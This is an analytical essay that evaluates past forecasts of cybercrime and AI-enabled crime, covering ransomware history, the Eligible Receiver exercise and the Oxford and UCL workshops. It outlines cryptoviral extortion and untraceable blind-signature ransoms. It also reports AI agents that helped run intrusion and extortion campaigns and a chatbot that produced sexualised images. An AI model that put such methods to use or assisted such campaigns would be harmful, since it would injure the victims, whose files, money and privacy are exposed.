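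This is reasonable because the Berkeley scenarios describe four different directions for the world, at least some of which exclude each other, so many of the events in them are bound never to happen. Counting those as errors would penalize the team for doing what it set out to do. Baines rightly adds that a forecast doesn't have to be completely accurate to be useful. Stories also reach people who would never read a white paper. Trend Micro turned Project 2020 into a web series of nine five-minute episodes, which won awards and coverage in USA Today.

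The defence is weaker for Project 2020, which described one world and then listed 17 threats outside the stories. The surrounding text also contains plain predictions, such as that "new challenges will emerge" from attacks on infrastructure and human implants. The people who say they were not predicting have also claimed credit for being right. When Trend Micro (2021) introduced Project 2030, it called Project 2020 "a fairly accurate prediction". Anyone who credits the project for the 84% must also count its omission of ransomware against it.

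Merrill and Weber's review is the more useful of the two self-assessments, even though it has no score. They identify a serious omission and a cause the next team can address, for example by inviting people who study criminal markets, whereas the other project's 84% doesn't show what to change. Still, both teams judged their own work after the events, and neither had published its criteria beforehand.

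In a fairer test, someone outside the project would write down, before the target date, which of its claims are specific enough to check and what evidence would settle each one. After that date, someone would also count how many of the important new crimes the scenarios had covered. The results would then be compared with a simple baseline, the old threat report carried forward unchanged, because scenarios that do no better than that report add no foresight.

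The claim that scenarios prepare people can also be tested. Organisers could give the stories to half of a group of security managers and the ordinary threat report to the other half, ask both for a plan, and see years later which plans would have coped better. A story that gets the crime wrong can still lead to a good plan. A company that took ICSPA's warning about data destruction seriously in 2013 and kept offline backups of its files could have restored them after a CryptoLocker infection without paying the ransom. By 2020 the same backups would still have saved the files, but would not have helped against a gang threatening to publish them.

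## Researchers and red teams who demonstrated attacks in the 1990s

Both scenario teams left out ransomware, although computer scientists had published its two main ingredients by 1996: an untraceable ransom payment and a way to lock a victim's files so that only the criminal could unlock them. The scientists designed a crime, and in one case built it, to show that it would work, not to predict what criminals would do by a certain year.

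### The untraceable ransom

In the early 1970s a man who called himself Kobayashi kidnapped the baby of a Japanese television actor and demanded five million yen, paid into his bank account. The police reprogrammed the bank's central computer to trace withdrawals as they happened, posted officers near the cash machines and caught him some days later. In *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes*, von Solms and Naccache (1992) asked how he could have got away with the money.

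Their answer was digital cash, which the cryptographer David Chaum had designed in the 1980s to stop banks from tracking what their customers bought. It relies on a *blind signature*, which lets a bank approve a digital coin without seeing it. The customer picks a random serial number *x* and a random "blinding factor" *r*, and sends the bank

$$B = r^3 f(x) \bmod n$$

where *f* is a public function that nobody can run backwards, and *n* is a large public number whose prime factors only the bank knows. Those factors let the bank, and nobody else, take the cube root of *B*. The bank deducts one unit of money from the customer's account and returns the root, which equals *r* times the cube root of *f*(*x*). The customer divides by *r* and keeps

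$$C = \sqrt[3]{f(x)} \bmod n$$

A coin consists of *x* and *C*. A shop checks it by cubing *C*, comparing the result with *f*(*x*), and asking the bank whether anyone has already spent it. The bank saw only *B* when it approved the coin, so it can't tell whose coin it is.

With this system, a kidnapper could collect a ransom without going near a cash machine. He would send the authorities a list of blinded numbers and order them to have the bank sign each one and to print the signed numbers in a newspaper. Any reader could see them, but only the kidnapper would know the blinding factors needed to turn them into money.

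In 1995 *Fair Blind Signatures*, by Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch, proposed a remedy in which a trusted third party could restore the link between a coin and its owner. But Chaum's company went bankrupt in 1998, and bitcoin, the digital money extortionists eventually used, has no bank that could operate such a safeguard.

### Extortion by encryption

Somebody had already tried to hold computer files to ransom in 1989, when about 20,000 people received a floppy disk in the post with a questionnaire about their risk of AIDS. After 90 restarts, the floppy disk's program scrambled the names of the files on the computer's hard disk and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post-office box in Panama. The same key scrambled and unscrambled the names, and the program contained it, so a specialist who took the program apart could repair the damage without paying.

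Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, removed this weakness with public-key encryption, which uses one key to lock data and a different one to unlock it. The unlocking key can't practically be worked out from the locking key. If a virus carries only the locking key, a specialist can read every line of its code and still be unable to recover the files. Each infected computer also gets its own random key, so a victim who pays can't unlock other victims' files.

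Young and Yung proved that the attack needs this kind of encryption. If everyone had unlimited computing power, a victim who had the virus could work out anything its author could, so either both could recover the data or neither could. Because real computers are limited, the author can hold a key that the victim can't calculate. The attack fails against a victim who has a recent backup.

They also built a working Macintosh virus that took up less than seven kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. It demanded a particular file from the victim instead of money, and it recorded a checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, that would show whether the victim had sent the real file.

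The paper is much vaguer about money. In the basic version of the attack, the victim's screen displays the telephone number of the virus's author, who would have been about as easy to catch as Kobayashi. Young and Yung did cite von Solms and Naccache on the dangers of electronic money, and they imagined a virus that would lock up the victim's own digital coins until the victim handed over half of them. In *Cryptovirology*, written for Communications of the ACM after the WannaCry attack of 2017, they recall proposing the extortion of electronic money and add, "This is what happens today using bitcoin." That gives them slightly too much credit, because their 1996 virus locked up money the victim already had, whereas most victims of ransomware own no bitcoin until they have to buy some.

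They warned that if operating systems came with strong encryption built in, virus writers "would not even have to understand cryptography". CryptoLocker, ransomware that appeared in 2013, used the encryption functions of Windows. They also designed a virus that would split its unlocking key among many infected machines, so that the victims would need one another's help. Criminals are not known to have used that design.

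### Seventeen years to a mass crime

By 2006 a program called Gpcode was locking files with public-key encryption, and its 2008 version used a key that antivirus companies couldn't break. Extortion with strong encryption remained a fairly small crime until CryptoLocker made it a mass one, 17 years after Young and Yung's paper. By 2017 Young and Yung could cite an estimate of $1 billion a year for the ransomware industry, and WannaCry had locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

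The lack of bitcoin before 2009 probably explains much of the delay. Earlier extortionists often demanded prepaid vouchers, which shops sold in small amounts and only in some countries. A bitcoin payment can be any size and cross any border, and no company can refuse to pass it on. CryptoLocker accepted vouchers as well as bitcoin, so cryptocurrency wasn't necessary for extorting a few hundred dollars from a household. It mattered more for large ransoms, such as the $17,000 that the Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center paid in 2016.

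Internet access also spread in those years. In 1995 the typical home computer was online only while its owner dialled in, and many people had never heard of the internet. But by 2008 Gpcode had both strong encryption and plenty of connected victims, which suggests that payment was the missing part.

Von Solms and Naccache were right that digital money would make ransoms easier to collect, but wrong about the details. Criminals mostly held files for ransom, not people, and bitcoin was not perfectly anonymous because its payments appear in a public ledger. When the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins in 2021, the FBI traced the payment and recovered about 64 of them.

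Young and Yung deserve more credit than any of the panels for describing a specific crime, its method and the best defence against it. They gave no date, so they get no credit for timing. A company that prepared for the attack in 1996 would have waited a long time for it, although backups were useful for other reasons.

Many people who heard them lecture were unconvinced, and for more than a decade the sceptics seemed to be right. Some argued that locking files gained an attacker nothing more than deleting them. This was a mistake, because an extortionist who has deleted the files has nothing left to sell. Others said no victim would ever pay. Testing the experimental virus on a Macintosh could not disprove that, because no real victim had to decide whether to pay.

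### Eligible Receiver

The American military also tested its defences by having people attack real computers. From 9 to 13 June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 without warning the defenders. According to *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), the roughly 30 attackers came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the US government change its policies. They used ordinary equipment and hacking tools commonly available on the internet.

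According to the briefing slides in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, the red team only simulated attacks on power systems and the 911 emergency telephone service, based on weaknesses that the organisers had assessed. Its intrusions into defence computers were real. The team changed and removed data, interrupted email and disrupted telephone service. A third phase, which stayed largely unknown until 2018, added mock terrorist attacks, including a ship hijacking and hostage-taking at satellite tracking stations. The team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, said it had the defenders "on the run by the third day" and had used only about 30% of what it could have.

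The real intrusions are strong evidence that the Pentagon's computers were badly protected. The evidence about the power grid is much weaker. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the team had to prove that it knew how to shut the grid down, but the Pentagon refused to publish the proof. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objected even more strongly to the 911 scenario, in which an internet message saying that 911 had failed would lead so many people to call that the system would collapse. Many internet users were already familiar with such hoaxes, and many people who depended on 911 had no internet access. The scenario relied on a guess about how the public would react, and the NSA hackers' technical skill was not evidence for that guess.

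Eight months later, in February 1998, real intruders broke into at least 11 military systems, in an incident that investigators named Solar Sunrise (National Security Archive, 2023). The United States was sending marines to the Persian Gulf at the time, and investigators traced the intrusions through a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. Officials therefore suspected an Iraqi attack. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California, whom an Israeli teenager had been guiding.

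| | Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Solar Sunrise, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 30 NSA staff | Two Californian boys and an Israeli teenager |
| Suspected or pretended attacker | North Korea, Iran and Cuba | Iraq |
| Method | Commonly available hacking tools | A well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system |
| Effect | Disrupted command and control | Stolen passwords, but no damaging use of systems or data |
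| Motive | Political pressure | "We did it for the power" |

According to the slides, Solar Sunrise confirmed the exercise's findings, and it did confirm those about the defenders. The Pentagon still had no effective warning system, its intrusion detection was inadequate, and investigators struggled to identify the attackers. The exercise led to a joint command for defending military networks, but not until December 1998, so it can't have prevented much by February of that year. The Register noted that a patch for the Solaris flaw had been available for months.

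Solar Sunrise did not confirm the exercise's assumptions about who would attack and why. In his Senate testimony, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, NSA director Minihan (1998) said that intention "transforms potential threat into active threat". In an exercise, the organisers supply the intention by telling the red team to attack. People who red-team AI models today are also told to attack, so their success shows what a motivated attacker could do but doesn't help estimate how many such attackers exist.

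### The electronic Pearl Harbor

Meanwhile, American officials and security companies were warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack by computer that would cripple the country. C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) traces the comparison to 1991. In a 1995 remark kept in Elon University's database, Ronald Gove of the defence contractor SAIC said that an attacker needed only "a PC, a modem, a little skill and a lot of patience". The Nation's *Preparing for a Digital 9/11* reported a 2012 warning by the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, that an attack by "nation states or violent extremist groups" could be as destructive as those of 11 September 2001.

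The warnings about terrorists were a false alarm. No terrorist group is known to have caused mass deaths or a long regional blackout by hacking. James Lewis, a former technology official in the Clinton administration, first saw the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995. OODA Loop quotes him as saying some years later that more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks had occurred since, without comparable headlines about cyberterrorism.

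A likelier reason for this than better security is that terrorists had easier ways to kill people. If security had prevented the attacks, terrorists should have carried them out in countries with weaker defences, and they didn't. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's senior analyst for technology, gave terrorists' easier methods as the reason in June 2001, in an article that the mailing list Information Security News reposted: "Bombs still work better than bytes." He expected only governments to develop the means for widespread, lasting damage. Gershwin had much the same knowledge of computers as the people giving the warnings, but he also compared hacking with the terrorists' alternatives.

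Some of the evidence behind the warnings was bad. Officials got the widely repeated figure of 250,000 intrusions into Pentagon computers in 1995 by multiplying about 500 reported incidents by 500, because they believed only 0.2% of intrusions were reported. Issues in Science and Technology also pointed out that an executive of SAIC, which sold computer security, was a main author of a 1997 Defense Science Board report that recommended spending $580 million on it. A financial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence than the Pentagon gave, though it doesn't make a forecast wrong.

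Those who defend the warnings reply that governments have since carried out serious attacks. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. In 2012 the Shamoon virus deleted data from 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company (Nelson, 2012, *Secretary Panetta Warns of a "Cyber-Pearl Harbor"*), and many experts suspected Iran. Russian military hackers later cut off electricity in Ukraine. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, former NSA official Stewart Baker argues that if you judge adversaries "by capabilities rather than intent", any country very good at cyberespionage could cause something that feels like a cyber Pearl Harbor.

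This defence is partly right. Warnings that named governments as attackers, as Panetta's did, correctly identified a type of attacker and a type of target. But the damage was far smaller than they suggested. The Ukrainians had their electricity back within hours, whereas the attack on Pearl Harbor killed more than 2,400 people. The evidence also suggests that the United States was one of the countries behind Stuxnet, the most famous of these attacks, although the warnings were about attacks on the United States.

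Baker's rule is sensible for planning defences, because a government can change its intentions faster than a company can rebuild a power grid. But it produces poor forecasts, because it treats every capable enemy as a likely attacker. It can also draw attention away from other threats. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of how Americans used the phrase from 1991 to 2016, reports a common criticism that the fixation on catastrophe distracted the country from Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Criminals who wanted money carried out one of the most disruptive attacks on American infrastructure so far, a ransomware infection that led Colonial Pipeline to shut its main fuel pipeline for several days.

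### How many known weaknesses attackers use

People remember Young and Yung's demonstration because criminals eventually copied it. To judge how well demonstrations predict crime, we'd also need to know how many demonstrated attacks criminals ignored. Nobody seems to have counted these for new types of crime, but security researchers have good counts for individual software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a program.

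Much of this research supports the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates daily how likely attackers are to use each published vulnerability in the next 30 days. Roytman and Jacobs (2019) reported in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* that attackers had used 5.5% of the vulnerabilities in their data. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* later put the share at about 6% of all published vulnerabilities, and IT Security Guru (2024) gives the counts behind that figure. The table compares them with November 2026 counts from *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), divided by the total number of published vulnerabilities in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026).

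| Evidence of use by attackers | Vulnerabilities used | Vulnerabilities published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation activity up to May 2024 | 13,807 | 237,687 | 5.8% |
| Open catalogues and sightings, 2026 | 3,690 | 332,207 | 1.1% |
| US government's list alone, 2026 | 1,766 | 332,207 | 0.5% |

The shares differ mainly because the researchers had different evidence. The prediction system draws on millions of observed attempts, many of which presumably failed, while the US government lists only vulnerabilities for which it has reliable evidence of attacks. By any of these counts, at least 94% of published vulnerabilities have no known attacks. Widespread exploitation is rarer still. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a finding that only 6% of exploited vulnerabilities affected more than one organisation in 100. Even using the highest share in the table, this means that fewer than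 four in every thousand published vulnerabilities affected that many organisations.

Demonstrating an attack doesn't seem to make attackers much more likely to use it. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found that by the end of 2025, attackers had used about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year, even though public demonstration code was common. The final share will be higher, because attackers sometimes take years to use a flaw.

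Attackers want few flaws, but they now exploit those few much sooner. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from around 550 days for vulnerabilities of 2019–2021 to between 3 and 11 days for those of 2024–2026. Part of that fall is an artefact, since nobody can yet have taken two years to exploit a flaw published in 2026, but it's too large to dismiss. The prediction system also gave less than a 10% chance of exploitation to 42% of the flaws that attackers exploited within a day. A low average rate of exploitation therefore offers little reassurance to someone who runs the affected software.

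Attackers have so far used flaws found with the help of AI about as rarely as other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. The AI company Anthropic has reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing, of which 126 had become published vulnerabilities and one had been used in a known attack. But most of the 23,000 aren't evidence of which flaws attackers prefer, because attackers can't choose a flaw they have never heard of.

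Neither 1% nor 6% is a good estimate of the probability that a newly demonstrated crime will catch on, because many vulnerabilities are in obscure programs and an attacker needs only one way into a system that has several. A type of crime such as ransomware can use almost any of them. A better estimate would come from listing every attack that researchers demonstrated at, say, the major security conferences of the 1990s, and checking which ones criminals later used and how soon.

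## Two workshops that forecast AI-enabled crime, 2017 and 2019

Experts met in Oxford in 2017 and at University College London (UCL) in 2019 to list the crimes that AI would make possible. At the time of the first workshop, nearly all the known attacks were demonstrations by security researchers, and experts at both workshops had to judge which of these methods criminals would take up. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cite a demonstration by the security company ZeroFox, whose program identified Twitter users' interests, wrote each user a tailored tweet with a link, and got many of them to click.

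### The Oxford workshop

The workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence" took place on 19 and 20 February 2017. Three research institutes organised it, and 11 of the 36 listed participants belonged to two of them, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Others came from AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, universities and think tanks, including specialists in drones, warfare and law. No listed participant came from a police force, a bank or a child-protection organisation, though Ross Anderson of Cambridge, who was listed, had done research showing how criminals actually robbed cash machines.

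On the first day the participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed threats and defences in small groups. On the second day a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. Nobody voted on the threats, so the report does not rank them or give probabilities. Its 26 authors say they still disagree about many things.

Brundage and colleagues considered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and divided the threats into three kinds. Digital threats included automated hacking, phishing and cloned voices. Physical threats came mainly from drones, robots and driverless cars, and political threats from surveillance, propaganda and fake video. Short stories illustrate some of these threats. In one, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside kills a finance minister, and in another, ransomware called WannaLaugh makes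 tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each. Brundage and colleagues say the stories are not definitive forecasts, so it would be unfair to score them. But elsewhere they state what they "expect", and those statements can be checked.

Attackers have always had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. Brundage and colleagues mainly argued that AI would weaken this trade-off, and they expected attacks to become both more numerous and more finely targeted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a week a fraudster can either send a million generic emails, of which one in 10,000 works, or research and write 50 personal ones, of which one in ten works. The generic emails catch 100 victims and the personal ones five. If software could write 10,000 personal emails a week and one in 20 worked, the fraudster would catch 500. Brundage and colleagues also expected people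 to be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

The table checks their more specific expectations five years after publication. The five years applied to the technology, not the crimes, but the report contains no other deadline.

| Expected in 2018 | What had happened by February 2023 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with cloned voices | Fraudsters apparently imitated a chief executive's voice in 2019 and took €220,000 from a British energy company | Appeared |
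| Fake videos of political leaders | Hackers put a fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender on a news site in 2022 | Appeared, but crude |
| Tailored phishing on a mass scale | Criminals were starting to experiment with ChatGPT, which was three months old | Unknown, probably late |
| Killing from a distance with AI's help | Israeli agents reportedly shot an Iranian nuclear scientist in 2020 with a remote-controlled gun that used AI | One case, by a state |
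| Attacks that make driverless cars crash | Researchers fooled the cars' software in tests | Demonstrated only |
| Swarms of thousands of tiny drones | No known attack | Did not appear |

The expectations about deception did better than those about machines. Even the one physical attack that came close needed the resources of a government.

Brundage and colleagues also report a 2017 survey in which 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a conference for hackers and security staff, thought that attackers would use AI within 12 months. No well-documented case from those 12 months has come to light. The majority may still have been right because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell an attack that used AI from one that relied on human labour or simple automation.

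### How UCL's delegates rated the crimes

The UCL workshop did produce a ranking. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes how 31 delegates spent two days in February 2019 rating crimes that might occur within about 15 years. Fourteen delegates came from universities, seven from private companies and ten from the public sector, including the National Crime Agency, the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime funded the work. Its director, Shane Johnson, said in Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime* that governments should act before new "crime harvests" occur. Ken Pease had used the term in the 1990s.

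The organisers had prepared a list of crimes from academic papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture. Delegates could add to it, and a crime did not have to be illegal yet. Working in mixed groups of four to six, they rated the crimes on four scales:

- **Harm** to the victims or to society.
- **Criminal profit**, which meant getting whatever the criminal wanted, such as money, terror or the ruin of somebody's reputation.
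- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Defeatability**, on which, confusingly, a high rating meant that the crime would be hard to stop.

The groups used a simple form of q-sorting. For each scale, a group had a grid of 16 squares in seven columns, which held one, two, three, four, three, two and one squares. The delegates wrote each crime on a sticky note, put it in a column from −3 (least worrying) on the left to +3 (most worrying) on the right, and moved the notes around as new crimes came up. Each outer column had room for only one note, so a group had to agree on the most harmful crime, but it didn't have to decide whether the eighth was worse than the ninth.

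The drawback of q-sorting is that it only compares crimes with each other. Even if every crime on a list were very harmful, one of them would still get −3 for harm.

Some details of the exercise are unclear. There are 18 categories of crime in the paper's abstract, but 20 in its text and in UCL's announcement. Neither number fits in a grid of 16 squares, so some groups probably never rated some of the crimes. The number of groups is six in the text but five in the caption of the ranking chart. With so few groups, one unusual rating could noticeably change a crime's average.

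### The severity score

The organisers averaged the groups' ratings and rescaled them so that each of the four scales had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then combined the four numbers for each crime:

$$\text{severity}=\min(a+d,\;h+p)$$

Here *a* is achievability, *d* is the difficulty of defeating the crime, *h* is harm and *p* is profit. The sum *a* + *d* stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and *h* + *p* for how bad it would be. The ranking uses the smaller of the two sums, so both must be high for a crime to reach the top of the list. The table shows the calculation for two crimes with invented ratings.

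| | Fraud with a cloned voice | Hijacking of driverless fuel tankers |
|---|---|---|
| Achievability + difficulty of defeat | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 |
| Harm + profit | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 2.2 + 1.9 = 4.1 |
| Severity (the smaller sum) | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| All four ratings added up | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Adding up the ratings would put the tankers first. The severity score puts them far behind the cloned voice, and they would stay there even if the delegates doubled their estimate of the harm. The score is a sensible way to stop spectacular but unlikely attacks from dominating the list.

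The formula also caps the severity of crimes that delegates rate low for harm and profit. A crime rated −1.5 for harm and −1.0 for profit can't score above −2.5 for severity, even if anyone with a telephone could commit it and no one could stop it. Underestimating a common crime's harm is therefore enough to keep it at the bottom of the ranking. Caldwell and colleagues concede that they didn't know how to weight the four scales, and call the result only broadly indicative.

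### The six crimes rated most serious

**Audio and video impersonation** ranked first. The delegates imagined, for example, a fake video call in which a son or daughter asks elderly parents for money. Greatrix notes in *AI enabled future crime* that criminals in Mexico had already tried this fraud with actors. The delegates foresaw that criminals would take up a technique from the laboratory, and the theft from the British energy company happened only a month after they met. In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were faked colleagues.

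The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to have a section on AI, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). It recorded 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. People over 60 are frequent targets, as the delegates expected. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older adults' share of the losses at $352 million and mentions calls in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress. These calls need only a voice, which is easier to fake than the live video the delegates described. But most of the losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

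This forecast was correct, though AI still accounts for a small part of recorded fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses, according to the totals in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low, and victims who never realised that a voice was fake can't report it. Other errors inflate the figures, because a victim may mistake a good human impersonator for AI.

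**Driverless vehicles as weapons** have not appeared. The delegates thought that one terrorist might send out several cars at once without recruiting drivers. They met after drivers had killed pedestrians in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York, and they rated driverless attacks highly achievable. By 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities, so a lack of such cars no longer explains the lack of attacks. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 rented a pickup truck and drove it himself. A terrorist who can drive gains little from a car whose safety systems he must first defeat. The CIA's Lawrence Gershwin had made a similar argument about bombs and hacking in 2001. The delegates' forecast covers the 15 years to 2034, so it is a false alarm only so far.

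The forecast of **tailored phishing** has probably come true, but nobody knows on what scale. Phishing and spoofing were among the most frequent complaints to the FBI in 2025. Business email compromise, which often starts with a message that seems to come from a boss, cost Americans $3 billion, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. But a complaint rarely shows whether a person or a program wrote the message. CU Times reports an FBI warning that chatbots can write such emails quickly, but the warning doesn't measure how many they have written.

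A 2024 experiment gives better evidence for the Oxford argument about scale. Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those who got an email that an AI system had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For generic phishing emails, 12% did. Software can therefore do much of the work of targeted phishing without making it less convincing, although volunteers in a study may be less careful than employees at work.

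**Disrupting AI-controlled systems** is another false alarm so far. The delegates feared power cuts, gridlock and failures in the food supply, but no attack on an AI system is known to have caused any of these. People who hijack AI tools have mostly wanted data or money, so they usually prefer to keep the system running.

The delegates foresaw **large-scale blackmail** but were mostly wrong about the method. They pictured software that would search email logs and browser histories for secrets and write a separate threat to each victim. In the simpler blackmail that spread among teenagers, an offender, often pretending to be a girl, persuades a boy to send a nude picture and then threatens to show it to his friends. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. According to its *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High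 Among UK Under 18s*, reports from British children in 2026 had already passed the total for 2025, and 95% involved boys. This kind of blackmail doesn't require AI, though criminals used an AI agent to help run an extortion campaign against organisations in 2025.

The delegates gave blackmail only an average rating for harm because each threat affects one person. Between October 2021 and March 2023, the FBI linked at least 20 suicides to the blackmail of minors over sexual pictures.

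**AI-written fake news** has grown enormously, if the category includes fake recordings. In January 2024, a political consultant used a computer imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. According to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), campaigns spent that $187 million on the American midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Not all of these ads were deceptive. Some just used AI in place of stock footage, but one showed a Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

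Most of this material came from campaigns and their allies, and much of it was probably legal. A jury acquitted even the New Hampshire consultant of criminal charges, although a regulator had fined him $6 million. The delegates had allowed for acts that weren't crimes, so they deserve credit for predicting the growth. It is still unknown whether such material changes votes, which was the harm they feared most.

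On a generous reading, four of the six have appeared. All six except blackmail are also in the Oxford report, which the UCL organisers had read. The earlier workshop therefore deserves some of the credit, and the agreement between the two workshops is weak evidence that either was right.

### Crimes lower on the list

The delegates could rate a crime medium or low because they thought it would do little harm, so a lower rating did not mean that the crime would never happen. The table gives the record for seven of the 14 lower-rated crimes.

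| Crime | Rating | Record to late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Hackers had AI agents do much of the work in an intrusion campaign in 2025 | Appeared |
| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Two people in China beat a tax system's face checks with animated photographs and issued false invoices worth about $76 million | Appeared, on a larger scale than expected |
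| Selling fake "AI" products | Medium | American prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app in 2025, alleging that workers in the Philippines did what its "AI" was supposed to do | Appeared |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | Drones in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, but Mexican drug gangs drop explosives from drones that people fly | Used in war, no known criminal case |
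| Crashing markets with automated trades | Medium | No known case | Did not appear |
| AI-written reviews | Low | An American ban on fake reviews in 2024 specifically covered those written by AI | Appeared |
| Burglar robots that enter through letterboxes | Low | No known case | Did not appear |

Learning-based cyberattacks probably belonged in the top group. The delegates thought these attacks would be harmful and profitable but were less sure that anyone could carry them out, which lowered the attacks' rank under the formula.

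The delegates ranked forgery last. They defined it as passing off machine-made art or music as somebody else's work, and reasoned that AI could not produce a physical painting that would fool an auction house. That was reasonable for paintings, but music does not need a physical object. In 2023 somebody committed the crime they had described on a small scale, selling fake recordings of the singer Frank Ocean to collectors for several thousand dollars.

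A much larger fraud with AI music only partly matches the forecast. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), the streaming service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. Criminals upload tracks and have automated accounts play them to collect royalties. The deception is about who is listening, so it would work even if the tracks were honestly labelled as AI music. The delegates never rated this kind of fraud, so it does not show that their last-place rating was wrong. They could have identified it, though. American prosecutors alleged in 2024 that one man had made more than $10 million this way and had begun around 2018, before the workshop, to buy AI-generated songs for it.

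AI-assisted stalking was also in the bottom group. There are no good counts of it, but it has happened. In 2025, a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty to stalking a professor for years. He had given chatbots her personal details so they could pose as her and invite strangers to her home. He had also made fake nude pictures of women he knew.

### The missing category: sexual images

Neither workshop treated AI-made sexual images as a separate crime. None of UCL's 20 crimes covers them, whether the person shown is an adult or a child.

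Ignorance of the technology can't explain this. In late 2017, Reddit users began putting women's faces into pornographic films, and the word "deepfake" comes from there. Brundage and colleagues mention these films in a single paragraph near the end of their chapter on political security, as an early sign that people will stop believing what they see and as evidence that websites can slow the spread of a harmful tool. They don't discuss the harm to the women whose faces were used. The delegates at the UCL workshop ranked fake video first but had no category for pornography made without consent. Seven months after the workshop, the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96% of them as this kind of pornography.

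The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) dates the charity's monitoring of AI images only to early 2023. Its counts since then have risen steeply:

| What the IWF counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos of child sexual abuse | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 |
| AI-made images of child sexual abuse | 4,512 in 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |
| Reports from children who thought a sexual image of them was faked | 397 in 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 |

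The video figures come from IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). The image figures come from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which adds that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The children's own reports are in IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

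Each count has weaknesses. Analysts find more when they search more. Children have been able to mark an image as faked only since 2025, so some of the increase in their reports may come from more of them knowing about the option. Not every image they reported was illegal, but ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, a notice from a local child-safeguarding board, says that 268 reports with suspected fakes had been confirmed as abuse material by the end of June 2026. The children's reports don't depend on how hard the analysts search, so more searching is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

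The pictures often show real people. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) says that the videos often include real and recognisable victims. UNICEF estimated in 2026, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Figures for adults are poorer, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that one chatbot, Grok, made about three million sexualised pictures, most of them of adults, in 11 days around New Year 2026.

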